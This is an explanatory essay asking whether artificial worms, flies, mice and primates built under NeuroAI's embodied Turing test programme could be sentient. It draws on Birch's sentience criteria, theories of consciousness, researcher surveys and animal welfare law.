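# Which artificial animals might be sentient: the worm, fly, mouse and primate stages of NeuroAI

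## The planned series of artificial animals and what it means to call one sentient

NeuroAI is a field in which researchers use knowledge of brains to design better AI, and use AI systems as models of brains. One of its projects is to build artificial animals, which are simulated creatures or robots meant to behave like a particular species. Some researchers propose to build them in a series that begins with worms and flies and ends with primates, and to judge each one by whether an observer can distinguish its behaviour from that of the living animal.

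Sentience, as animal welfare researchers use the word, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Almost everyone who studies the matter thinks that monkeys can suffer, but there is serious disagreement about flies and even more about worms. If a living mouse is sentient, we have to ask whether a machine that does everything a mouse does is sentient too. The same question arises for an artificial worm, though nobody is sure whether living worms are sentient.

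### The embodied Turing test

The plan for the series comes from *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023). Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, wrote the first draft, and his 26 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern machine learning. They complained that AI could beat any human at chess but could not walk to the shelf, take down the chess set and lay out the pieces. From the roboticist Hans Moravec they took the idea that abstract thought evolved recently and depends on a far older ability to sense and move. If so, most of the work of building general AI is matching what animals do with their bodies, and the remaining step to human intelligence would be fairly small.

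In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a human judge conversing with it cannot tell it from a person. Zador and his co-authors proposed an "embodied Turing test" that judges bodily behaviour instead of conversation. An artificial animal, whether a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. The test differs between species because their abilities differ. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. In 2023 no AI system was close to passing.

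The plan goes species by species for two reasons. First, evolution built animal behaviour in layers, and engineers could do the same. Nearly all animals move towards food and away from threats. Other layers add the abilities to combine sight with smell, find the way back to a remembered place, and weigh a possible reward against a possible danger. Even worms have some version of most of these, and fish and mammals have more elaborate ones. Second, laboratories have studied a handful of species for decades and hold large stores of data on how they behave, how their bodies work and how their neurons fire. The list therefore consists of common laboratory animals, in this order: worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. Four stages are enough to span this range: worm, fly, mouse (representing rodents) and primate.

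What counts as passing can vary, because Zador and colleagues let research groups tune each species' test to their own interests, such as control of movement, learning, memory or social behaviour. One group could pass an artificial mouse because it walks like a mouse, while another could require a large part of the ethogram, the catalogue of everything the species does. Scientists treat behaviour such as tending a wound or weighing an electric shock against food as a marker, an observable feature whose presence raises the probability of sentience. A walking test includes no behaviour of this kind, so an artificial mouse that has passed only that test has matched the living mouse in almost nothing that bears on pain.

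Even the fullest version of the test measures only behaviour. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, object that two systems can produce the same behaviour through different internal processes. They would also compare the model's internal activity with brain recordings, and would pass the model only if it differs from an animal's brain by no more than one animal's brain differs from another's. Their test is meant to identify good models of the brain, not to detect feeling, but anyone who thinks experience depends on what happens inside an animal has reason to prefer it to a purely behavioural test.

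Researchers still advocate this programme. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) call for simulated agents with realistic bodies in physically realistic worlds, alongside experiments on animals from simple invertebrates to complex vertebrates. They also suggest that engineers might build "artificial emotions" by first giving an agent some way to detect what is painful or pleasant. Their reason is that emotions might help guide the agent's behaviour. An agent might detect damage without feeling pain, but some people in the field are considering deliberately building in something like pain. Zador and his co-authors had earlier mentioned consciousness only to warn how easily people attribute it to chatbots.

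### Sentience, intelligence and self-awareness

The definition of sentience given above comes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who led the team that reviewed the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) defines a sentient being as one with the capacity for "valenced" experiences, which are experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. A sentient being must therefore have experiences, as a child chasing a ball does and the ball does not, and some of them must have valence. A creature that had experiences, but none that felt pleasant or unpleasant, would not be sentient in this sense. Pain is the usual example of a valenced experience, but hunger, breathlessness and comfort are others.

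Some scientists use the word "sentient" far more loosely. In 2022 a research team grew about a million neurons in a dish, connected them to the video game Pong and reported that the neurons exhibited sentience, which the team defined as "responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes". Birch objects that any living cell would probably qualify on that definition, including the cells of a brain-dead patient. Almost any artificial animal with sensors and some ability to adapt would qualify too, so the definition would not help us identify which ones might suffer.

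Sentience is also distinct from intelligence, which the embodied Turing test is meant to measure. Being in pain takes no skill at reasoning or planning, and a machine might do both very well while feeling nothing, so an artificial mouse's result on the test does not settle whether it feels anything. Nor does sentience require self-awareness, the grasp of oneself as a single being that lasts through time. An animal could be in pain without thinking that it is. Birch allows that, in nature, sentience may turn out always to come with at least a little intelligence or selfhood, but he sees no reason to assume so in advance. Intelligence does make sentience easier to investigate, because a more intelligent animal can succeed at more kinds of experiment and so has more ways of showing what it feels.

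Brain size is another poor guide, though the four animals differ greatly in it. The hermaphrodite form of the tiny roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. The brain of an adult female fruit fly has 139,255, according to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on virtual flies. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, gives about 166,700 for a male fly, but that figure covers the whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that serves the legs and wings. A mouse's brain has roughly 70 million neurons, and a rhesus macaque monkey's has roughly 6 billion.

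These figures do not measure sentience. Birch points out that the human brain has some 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back that helps to control movement, and only about 16 billion in the cortex. Yet there is no evidence that the cerebellum helps to generate conscious experience, and people born without one can have otherwise normal cognitive development. How neurons are organised seems to matter much more than how many there are. A five-day-old zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, not far from the fly's total, but its brain is organised very differently. A tiny count is some reason to doubt that a nervous system has room for whatever sentience requires, but it is weak evidence and doesn't help to distinguish, for example, a mouse from a monkey.

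### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

Nobody can currently prove that a fly is or is not sentient. Birch contrasts this problem with the structure of DNA, which was disputed in the 1950s but is now settled. He does not expect research to settle sentience in the same way, because people disagree about what experience is and which parts of a brain produce it, as well as about what particular animals do. Lawmakers still have to decide which animals the law covers. Britain, for example, had to decide whether to include crabs when drafting what became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

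Requiring proof of sentience would exclude every animal, strictly speaking even the mouse. Current theories are also too immature to rule out anything with certainty, so protecting whatever science cannot rule out would mean protecting everything. Birch puts two grades between these extremes.

A system is a *sentience candidate* if the evidence about it meets two conditions:

- it implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore when making policy decisions that affect the system; and
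- it is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare, and to design and assess precautions against them.

A system is an *investigation priority* if it falls short of candidacy but meets two other conditions:

- further investigation could plausibly lead people to recognise it as a candidate; and
- human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

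Both grades describe the state of the evidence, not how much an animal feels. An animal can be a candidate without being probably sentient, because a realistic possibility is enough. The word "irresponsible" involves a value judgement, as Birch acknowledges, so two people who agree on every experiment could still disagree about whether an animal qualifies. The grades replace a question that current evidence can't answer with one that it can. They also allow for ignorance, because where hardly anyone has looked for evidence, Birch would have scientists look before anyone designs precautions by guesswork.

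The definitions refer to systems rather than animals, so they can apply to software. An artificial animal automatically meets one of the conditions, since human activity affects everything that happens to it. The requirement that the evidence be rich enough to guide precautions could be harder to meet, because vets have a fair idea of what hurts a mouse, but someone would first have to work out what would count as hurting a simulated one.

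### Three ways of building an artificial animal

An *emulation* is software that reproduces the working of a particular nervous system neuron by neuron. Its builders start from a connectome, a map of the connections between the neurons. They have to estimate what the map leaves out, including the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell (Mineault, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026).

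An *imitation-trained model* is an artificial network trained on recordings of an animal until it moves a virtual body the way the animal moves its own. The network does not copy the animal's wiring.

In *simulated evolution*, a program generates a population of virtual creatures, keeps those that do best in a virtual environment, lets them reproduce with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Nobody copies an animal's brain or movements into the creatures, so any likeness to a real species comes from similar problems favouring similar solutions.

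The 2023 proposal allows for all three methods. It recommends connectomes and behavioural recordings as guides for the builders, and it mentions "evolving artificial organisms" to pass the test. The methods also overlap in practice. If a researcher selects virtual creatures for their resemblance to a filmed fly, evolution becomes a way of imitating the fly. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation based on a worm's connectome, connected to a virtual fly's body through an artificial network trained to control the legs. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one. A machine can thus be called "connectome-based" even when its wiring comes from a different animal than the one it imitates. For any artificial animal, it is therefore worth asking which parts its builders copied and which they trained.

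### Two questions and two thresholds

In 2014 Birch read about a project that had used a software version of the worm's nervous system to control a small Lego robot. He wondered whether, if a worm could be sentient, a neuron-by-neuron emulation of one could be sentient too. Answering whether the living worm is sentient would not settle whether copying its nervous system preserves sentience, or vice versa.

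Evidence that a living animal is sentient comes from its behaviour and nervous system. More experiments on flies can make their sentience look more or less likely, but can't settle whether a digital copy of a sentient fly would also be sentient. That depends partly on whether computational functionalism is true, which philosophers dispute. Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is enough for experience, whatever material performs them. Someone who thinks experience needs living tissue will deny that any digital animal in the series is sentient, however exact the copy. A functionalist still has to ask whether a particular copy performs the right computations, and the answer may differ between an emulation and an imitation-trained model even if they behave alike.

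Each question has its own threshold, which depends on the rule for what counts as possibly sentient. The *animal threshold* is the lowest stage whose living animal counts. The *artificial threshold* is the lowest stage whose artificial animal would count if it matched the living one. A strict rule might admit only sentience candidates, while a looser one might also admit investigation priorities. Loosening the rule either leaves a threshold where it was or moves it down the series, towards the worm.

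If the only reason to suspect that an artificial animal can feel is its likeness to the living one, the artificial threshold cannot be lower than the animal threshold, because any doubt about the living animal also applies to the copy, and there are further doubts about the copy. The artificial threshold may fall at the same stage or a higher one, or it may not exist. For example, a person who is certain that mice suffer and that no computer ever could has an animal threshold but no artificial one.

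## How scientists decide which animals may be sentient

Finding an animal threshold requires a rule for deciding which animals count, and researchers have proposed several. One is to count markers of sentience in an animal's behaviour and nervous system. Another relies on a single advanced kind of learning. A third is to identify which parts of the brain produce experience, then check whether the animal has them or something with the same function. Governments have also drawn lines, partly for reasons that have little to do with science. Monkeys qualify under all of these rules and mice under nearly all, but the results for flies differ, and worms rarely receive more than a recommendation for further research.

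### Counting markers

*Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight criteria for judging the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Scientists reasonably disagree about every theory of consciousness, so the review looks for features that several theories treat as relevant instead of relying on one theory. Birch compares the criteria to symptoms of a disease, each of which makes a diagnosis more likely without settling it. A feature can serve as a criterion if it raises the probability of sentience on at least one credible theory and lowers it on none.

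The reviewers started from a list that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics drew up in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. Some of the old criteria were too narrow, such as one that required receptors for opioids, because an invertebrate might regulate pain with other chemicals. Others were too easy to meet. The 1991 list counted any response that worked like a human's response to something painful, but a person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away by reflex, before the pain arrives. The revised criteria are:

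1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli such as extreme heat.
2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Its own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as anaesthetics and opioids, change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they eased pain.
5. It makes motivational trade-offs, weighing a harm against a reward flexibly enough to suggest that it compares the two on a common scale.
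6. It protects injuries flexibly, for example by tending or guarding a wound, in a way that suggests it represents where on its body the injury is.
7. It learns to associate harmful events with neutral signals, or learns new ways of avoiding harm.
8. When injured, it values painkillers: it learns to take them, prefers a place where it can get them, or puts them ahead of needs such as food.

The first four criteria concern the nervous system and the last four concern behaviour. All eight focus on pain, partly because earlier experiments had and partly because pain matters so much in welfare law. Birch later regretted this focus a little, since an animal might have other good or bad feelings without showing the usual signs of pain.

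Birch describes an experiment on pygmy octopuses that illustrates the kind of evidence the behavioural criteria call for. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook gave octopuses a choice of three chambers with different patterns on the walls. Octopuses injected with acetic acid in a chamber they had liked came to avoid it, and to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. They also scraped at the skin at the injection site, and stopped after the anaesthetic. If an octopus had merely linked the pattern on the wall with the acid, the sight of the pattern should have set off the scraping. Instead, the octopuses changed where they wanted to be, which suggests that something in their brains was rating places as good or bad.

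The learning criterion was the hardest to word. It originally covered very simple learning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal that overlaps in time with a harmful event. But people can learn such links from images shown too briefly to notice, and a rat's spinal cord can learn them when disconnected from the brain. In 2022 the reviewers tightened the criterion to require more than this simple learning.

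For each criterion, the reviewers record how confident they are that a group of animals meets it. "Very high" confidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" confidence means that the evidence has convinced them although some doubt remains. They use "medium" where they have worries about the reliability of the studies, and "low", "very low" or "no" confidence where evidence is thin or missing. Low confidence therefore doesn't mean that the animal probably fails. To reach a verdict, they count only the criteria that earn high or very high confidence:

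| Criteria met | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong evidence of sentience |
| 5–6 | Strong evidence |
| 3–4 | Substantial evidence |
| 2 | Some evidence |
| 0–1 | Sentience unknown, or unlikely if good studies show that the other markers are absent |

Octopuses met seven criteria and true crabs met five. Lobsters and crayfish met three, which counts as substantial evidence. Farmed penaeid shrimps met only one, mainly because hardly anyone had studied them. The reviewers think welfare law should treat animals that meet five or more criteria as sentient. They think including animals that meet three or four may still be reasonable, for example if close relatives meet more. They call the scheme a rule of thumb because some criteria are stronger evidence than others. Valuing painkillers is persuasive on its own, whereas an animal could easily have nociceptors and feel nothing.

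Of the four animals in the series, the mouse and the monkey easily meet the criteria. Birch and colleagues note that laboratory rats would meet all eight, and they accept inferences from well-studied species to close relatives. A later review applied the same criteria to insects and found that adult flies meet six. Birch is confident only that nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*, have nociceptors, which would put them in the lowest grade. The philosophers Liz Irvine and Kristin Andrews interpret the same criteria more generously.

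### Whether five out of eight is enough

The criteria themselves don't show that the line belongs at five, but Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) defend it with a precedent in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, including some birds. Fischer and his colleagues scored birds on the eight criteria using the research available in 1969. Birds met only three with high confidence, and much of the evidence came from pigeons. Nobody had tested whether an injured bird would guard a wound or seek a painkiller. Most people now think that protecting birds was right, so it is hard to argue that five criteria are too few.

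One objection is that people in 1970 already had good reason to think birds were sentient, whatever the published research showed. Fischer and colleagues answer that it was far easier then to regard a bird as an automaton. Behaviourism, which held that science should not concern itself with inner experience, was still very influential in psychology, and many people thought consciousness required language or a mammal's cortex. This is a fair answer about the beliefs of the time, but it is less clear that anyone today can judge the decision without being swayed by the fifty years of bird research that followed. The precedent is also modest, because the extension left out birds used in farming and research.

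Another worry is that something can meet several of the criteria without feeling anything. An unconscious person still meets four, because they have nociceptors, integrative brain regions and pathways between the two, and they respond to painkillers. Rats that have lost the upper parts of their brains still protect themselves flexibly, and cats in the same state can learn simple associations. The case for flies therefore depends heavily on the two behavioural criteria they meet, associative learning and motivational trade-offs. Fischer and colleagues accept that strong evidence in this scheme doesn't guarantee sentience, or even necessarily make it more likely than not. The threshold is meant for deciding when to take precautions, and it allows some false alarms so that fewer animals that suffer are missed.

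They still want fewer false alarms, and suggest three changes. The first is to count a clear failure on a criterion as evidence against sentience. At present it scores zero, the same as a criterion nobody has tested. The second is to give the criteria different weights, so that valuing painkillers might be worth two points and associative learning one. The third is to give less credit for weak studies, which might earn only a quarter of the available points.

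Fischer and colleagues' third suggestion is to make better use of evolutionary history. Reviewers have usually graded a whole order of insects from evidence on a few species, so the tiny parasitic wasps that make up most of the bees' order are graded on evidence from bees. Meanwhile, fleas are not credited with nociceptors because nobody has looked for them, although every insect studied so far has the kind of genes that nociceptors use. This matters less for the artificial fly because it is modelled on the fruit fly, which is among the most studied animals in the world. Fischer and colleagues expect that their changes might alter which precautions insects deserve, but not whether insects deserve any.

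### Unlimited associative learning

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka proposed a single marker instead of a list. They took their method from origin-of-life research, where the chemist Tibor Gánti had listed the features of a minimal living thing and looked for one ability that would require all of them. Ginsburg and Jablonka listed features that most researchers associate with even the simplest consciousness, including binding separate sensations into one scene, selective attention, holding information over time, flexible judgements of good and bad, and telling one's own body from the rest of the world. They then looked for an ability that an animal could have only if it had all the features on their list.

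Their answer was unlimited associative learning, which is an open-ended ability to learn, within one lifetime, what things and actions lead to and how good or bad they are. No animal learns literally without limit. The point of the name is the contrast with limited associative learning, in which an animal links simple signals or ready-made actions to reward or punishment. The unlimited kind has several components:

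- The animal can learn about a combination of features as distinct from its parts, so that a blue square can mean food when other blue things and other squares do not.
- It can learn about stimuli and actions that are new to it, including ones for which evolution has not prepared it.
- It can build chains. Once a tone predicts food, a light that predicts the tone becomes attractive too (second-order conditioning).
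- It can connect two events with a gap in time between them (trace conditioning).
- It can quickly revise the value of something it has learned when circumstances change.

Ginsburg and Jablonka find this ability in nearly all vertebrates, in some arthropods (the group that contains insects and crustaceans), and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. The mouse and the monkey qualify easily. *C. elegans* can learn, but only in the limited way. The evidence for flies is less clear, because researchers have documented such learning much more fully in some other insects, notably bees. Fruit flies have shown at least one component of the ability. In 2022, Dhruv Grover and colleagues trained them to connect a visual signal with an event that came after a gap, and found that a distraction during the gap disrupted the learning.

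According to Ginsburg and Jablonka, an animal with this learning ability is conscious, but an animal without it might be conscious in some simpler way, so the worm's failure does not prove that it feels nothing. Their claim that animals with the ability are conscious is open to doubt, because it assumes that nothing could learn this way unconsciously. Research on people gives that assumption some support. People can learn to blink just before a puff of air that comes a second after a tone, and they seem to learn this more readily when they are aware of how the two are related. In one careful study using images shown too briefly to notice, people learned the association only when the gap was 17 milliseconds or less. Birch considers such findings inconclusive, and treats sophisticated learning as one of several reasons to take an animal's sentience seriously.

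### Which parts of the brain experience may need

Many neuroscientists would start from the brain. They know a good deal about which regions matter for experience in people, and can ask which animals have the same regions or equivalents. But they disagree about which regions are essential. Birch does not try to settle the dispute. He sorts the theories into five positions, from the least generous to animals to the most, and argues that scientists who disagree about which one is true could still agree that all five are realistic:

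- *R1:* Sentience requires mechanisms that only primates have, for example in the granular prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and control.
- *R2:* Sentience requires the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, so only mammals have it.
- *R3:* Mammals need the neocortex, but other animals can manage with different structures that do comparable work, as birds may.
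- *R4:* Sentience requires only older structures beneath the cortex, above all the midbrain, which every vertebrate has, but animals without a backbone lack it.
- *R5:* The midbrain is enough in vertebrates, and other structures that do comparable work, such as the central complex in an insect's brain, can be enough elsewhere.

Each position has serious defenders. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory, which ties experience to a demanding kind of higher-order thought, falls under R1. Most theories that require the brain to broadcast information widely, or to feed signals back to earlier stages of processing, fall under R3. Bjorn Merker and Jaak Panksepp consider the midbrain central to experience and could accept either R4 or R5. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein defend R5 for insects.

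Birch leaves out theories at both extremes because neither has enough evidence to guide decisions about welfare, though he doesn't claim that either is impossible. Sentience cannot plausibly require language, because people who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they went through. The opposite extreme is the idea that a spinal cord could feel something by itself. Doctors and courts already reject this in practice when they allow surgeons to take organs from a brain-dead donor whose spinal cord still works.

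Much of the disagreement makes no difference for these four animals. The threshold is the mouse under both R2 and R4, although they rest on different accounts of the brain and differ about fish. Under R1 it is the monkey, and under R5 it is the fly if the central complex does what Barron and Klein think it does. Under R3 it is the mouse, as under R2 and R4, unless some part of the fly's brain does what a cortex does, which is harder to establish. None of the five clearly includes the worm. *C. elegans* has a ring of about 185 neurons in its head, which researchers increasingly call a brain, but nobody has shown that it does what a midbrain does.

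On the map, one credible theory can be enough to make an animal a sentience candidate, even if most scientists hold a different view, provided there is positive evidence that the animal has what the theory requires. This is why Birch draws his own line so low.

### Where researchers put the line

Birch counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects as sentience candidates. He thinks the evidence on bees and fruit flies is sufficient by itself. He includes other insects for consistency. Scientists extend candidacy to every fish because all fish share certain midbrain structures, even though they have studied these in only a few species, and all adult insects likewise share a central complex. He admits that an equally careful panel might classify the less-studied insects as investigation priorities. Birch himself classifies nematodes as investigation priorities, along with insect larvae, whose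 central complex has not fully developed. An artificial fly modelled on a maggot would therefore have a weaker claim than one modelled on an adult. The animal threshold is the fly if only candidates qualify, and the worm if investigation priorities also qualify.

Other researchers endorsed a similar position in *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, published in April 2024. It states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It adds that ignoring this possibility is irresponsible when making decisions that affect these animals. The Declaration doesn't mention worms, but it doesn't exclude them either, because its list of invertebrates is introduced with "at minimum". It is about conscious experience in general, so someone could sign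 it while doubting that a fly's experiences, if it has any, feel good or bad.

According to an announcement of the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, its organisers worked out the text with 39 scholars and then invited people with relevant expertise to sign if they agreed. More than 280 researchers signed at first, and the number later reached 480. *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* criticised the declaration as a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. The signatures show that the position is respectable, but they can't show how common it is, because people were invited to sign only if they agreed.

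Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, asked 100 animal behaviour researchers which groups of animals have emotions. Of these researchers, 98% attributed emotions to most or all non-human primates and 89% to most or all other mammals. The figure was 53% for fish, about 25% for insects and 21% for "other invertebrates", a category that groups worms with crabs and snails. Fewer researchers attributed consciousness to most or all non-human primates (92%) and other mammals (73%), which may be because the survey defined consciousness as self-awareness.

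Many more respondents thought that at least some insects have emotions (67%). Even so, the low figures for insects and worms partly reflect uncertainty. Respondents were less confident, on average, about the groups of animals to which they attributed emotions less widely, and the two measures correlated almost perfectly. Very few were confident that any group lacked emotions. One respondent, who had denied consciousness to all other animals, explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess." Kinship with humans also influenced the answers of 68% of respondents, although 81% said that an animal did not need to be closely related to us to have emotions. The sample was small and self-selected, and nearly half were graduate students, so the exact percentages do not deserve much weight.

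Philosophers rank the animals in much the same order. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, though not everyone answered every question. According to a blog's summary of the results, SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 89% thought that cats are conscious, 65% thought that fish are, 35% flies and 24% worms. Only 3% thought that the AI systems of 2020 were conscious, but 39% thought that future ones would be, slightly more than the share who thought that flies are.

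### Where the law puts the line

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 creates a committee to check whether the government properly considers the welfare of sentient animals when it makes policy. The first draft covered only vertebrates. After the 2021 review, the government added all cephalopods and all decapods, including penaeid shrimps, for which there was little evidence. The reviewers had recommended including all decapods partly because a law that covered only one of the two suborders would have confused the officials applying it. Flies and worms fall outside the Act. Their exclusion does not reflect a judgment of the evidence, because the government had asked the review team to look only at cephalopods and decapods.

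The European Union's 2010 directive on research animals covers vertebrates and cephalopods. An expert panel had recommended adding decapods, but representatives of the biosciences objected to the paperwork and lawmakers left them out. The EU's Lisbon Treaty calls animals "sentient beings" without specifying which animals.

American law departs furthest from the science. The Animal Welfare Act covers only warm-blooded animals, which rules out flies and worms. Since 2002 it has also excluded rats and mice bred for research, including the laboratory mouse on which the artificial one is modeled, though a wild mouse can still count as an animal. The Act covers monkeys, and since 1985 it has required laboratories to consider their psychological welfare. No one thinks that breeding a mouse for research stops it from feeling pain, so the Act's definition of an animal is a poor guide to sentience.

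The table sets these rules against the four living animals. "Fly" means an adult fly.

| Rule | Worm | Fly | Mouse | Monkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least five of the eight criteria | No, though some philosophers count more generously | Yes (six) | Yes, by inference from rats | Yes |
| Unlimited associative learning | No, only limited learning | Unclear, some components shown | Yes | Yes |
| R1: primate mechanisms | No | No | No | Yes |
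| R2: neocortex | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| R3: neocortex or equivalent | No known equivalent | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| R4: midbrain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| R5: midbrain or equivalent | No known equivalent | Yes, if the central complex is equivalent | Yes | Yes |
| Birch's placement | Investigation priority | Sentience candidate | Sentience candidate | Sentience candidate |
| New York Declaration | Not named | Realistic possibility | Strong support | Strong support |
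| UK Sentience Act 2022 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU research directive 2010 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| US Animal Welfare Act | No | No | Not if bred for research | Yes |

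## What matching an animal's behaviour shows about a machine

All of these rules are for living animals, so judging whether an artificial mouse is sentient requires an argument from the mouse to the machine. Philosophers disagree mainly about what the machine has to share with the animal. Some require copied wiring, others require matching behaviour, and a third group looks for similar mechanisms of thought.

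### From a candidate animal to a candidate copy

Birch's version, in *The Edge of Sentience*, is about neuron-by-neuron emulations. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A living animal, such as an adult fly or a mouse, shows a pattern of behaviour that makes it a sentience candidate.
2. A complete emulation of its nervous system, controlling a virtual or robotic body, shows the same pattern.
3. It is a realistic possibility that copying everything the behaviour requires also copies sentience.
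4. It would be irresponsible to ignore that possibility when deciding how to treat the emulation.
5. The emulation is therefore a sentience candidate too.

Birch does not conclude that the emulation feels anything. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that sentience is more probable in the animal than in its software copy. This is consistent with the argument, because a candidate needs only a realistic possibility of sentience, and the animal and its copy can both have that without being equally likely to feel pain. The argument also does not justify ranking a copy above the original animal. Birch classifies the worm as an investigation priority, which ranks below a candidate, so he would not treat even a perfect emulation of a worm as a candidate.

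The premise most open to dispute is that copying what the behaviour requires might also copy sentience. It assumes only that computational functionalism might be true. Birch's example of emulation is software that lets a Windows computer do everything a Nintendo Game Boy does. Someone who uses it to play Tetris is really playing Tetris, even without a Game Boy. If experience is like Tetris in this respect, an emulated mouse has whatever experiences a real mouse has.

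Functionalists disagree about how closely a machine must copy a brain to be sentient. Some think it is enough to reproduce a general type of computation, such as a central "workspace" that broadcasts information to the rest of the brain. If they are right, a neuron-by-neuron emulation copies far more detail than sentience requires. Others think the processes inside each neuron also matter, in which case an emulation could behave exactly like a mouse and still lack what makes the mouse feel. Birch accepts that this is conceivable, but says we should not assume that an emulation lacks sentience, because if we were wrong, researchers could run painful experiments on sentient software without limit.

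Candidacy also requires enough evidence to design precautions. Emulations can meet this requirement more easily than other machines because their builders know which simulated cells correspond to the animal's harm receptors. The builders can see when those cells fire and could switch them off.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a similar rule ten years earlier. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) accepts that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and suggests judging their treatment by analogy with real ones. He told the technology site Gizmodo that it might be best to assume that any emulation could have "the same mental processes" as its original. According to a summary of his talk *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), an experiment too painful to perform on a living mouse may also be too painful to perform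 on an emulated one.

Sandberg's assumption covers any emulation, whereas Birch's argument applies only once the emulation shows the behaviour that made the animal a candidate for sentience. An early, faulty mouse emulation that only twitched, for example, would not qualify under Birch's argument but would already deserve some care under Sandberg's assumption.

### Equivalent behaviour or equivalent minds

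A broader argument ignores how anyone built the machine. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, sets it out like this:

1. If a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave in roughly the same way as such beings.
3. It can therefore be right to give robots significant moral status.

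A being has moral status if there are ethical limits on how others may treat it. Danaher's "ethical behaviourism" is a position about the evidence for moral status. We can't observe another creature's pain directly, so we infer it from what the creature does, and Danaher thinks that this has to be enough for robots as well. He doesn't deny that animals have inner experiences, or that these may be the ultimate reason why animals matter. He applies the same reasoning to the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that acts exactly like a person but experiences nothing. He argues that we ought to treat it like anyone else, because we could never find out that it lacked experience.

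The argument applies only to artificial versions of animals that people "widely agree" matter. In the planned series, that includes monkeys and mice but not flies or worms, so the argument wouldn't apply even to a flawless artificial fly. Birch's argument extends further down the series because an animal can be a candidate for sentience while experts still disagree about it.

*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) criticises the idea that behaviour settles the matter. It interprets the strongest version of Danaher's theory as relying on inference to the best explanation. Pain is the best explanation we have for why an injured dog yelps, but a better explanation for a robot's yelp may be that a programmer made it do so. Knowing what a robot is and how it resembles living things can therefore be relevant.

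Danaher can partly answer this, because he counts brain activity as a kind of behaviour. But if a neuroscientist may look inside the mouse, it is hard to see why an engineer shouldn't look inside the robot, which may work differently. In *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?*, Shevlin (2021) prefers to compare mechanisms. On his "cognitive equivalence strategy", a machine deserves moral consideration to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with animals that already deserve it. An artificial mouse that gave up food to avoid a shock would have a stronger claim if it compared the food and the shock in the way a mouse does than if it had merely learned when mice give up food. Danaher still preferred to judge by behaviour in his reply, *What Matters for Moral Status*.

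None of these arguments excludes a machine just for being made of silicon. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, argues that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If two beings had the same mental lives and relationships, it would be arbitrary to favour one for being made of cells. What a machine is made of could still be evidence about whether it has a mental life.

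### Why markers are harder to read in a machine

Markers such as guarding a wound are good evidence of sentience in animals partly because animals share our biology and ancestry, which are not on the list of markers. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, argue that this shared background justifies applying a sign of consciousness identified in humans to other species. A mouse guards a sore paw using nerves, hormones and brain structures that it inherited from the same ancestors we did. If pain explains the behaviour in us, it probably explains it in the mouse too.

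This support weakens as animals become more distant from us. Flies and humans last shared an ancestor a very long time ago, and their brains are organised differently. Even so, both are made of cells, and they share many genes and some of the evolutionary pressures their ancestors faced. A machine shares none of these things with us. Browning and Veit conclude that we cannot justifiably use any current indicator developed in humans to detect consciousness in machines.

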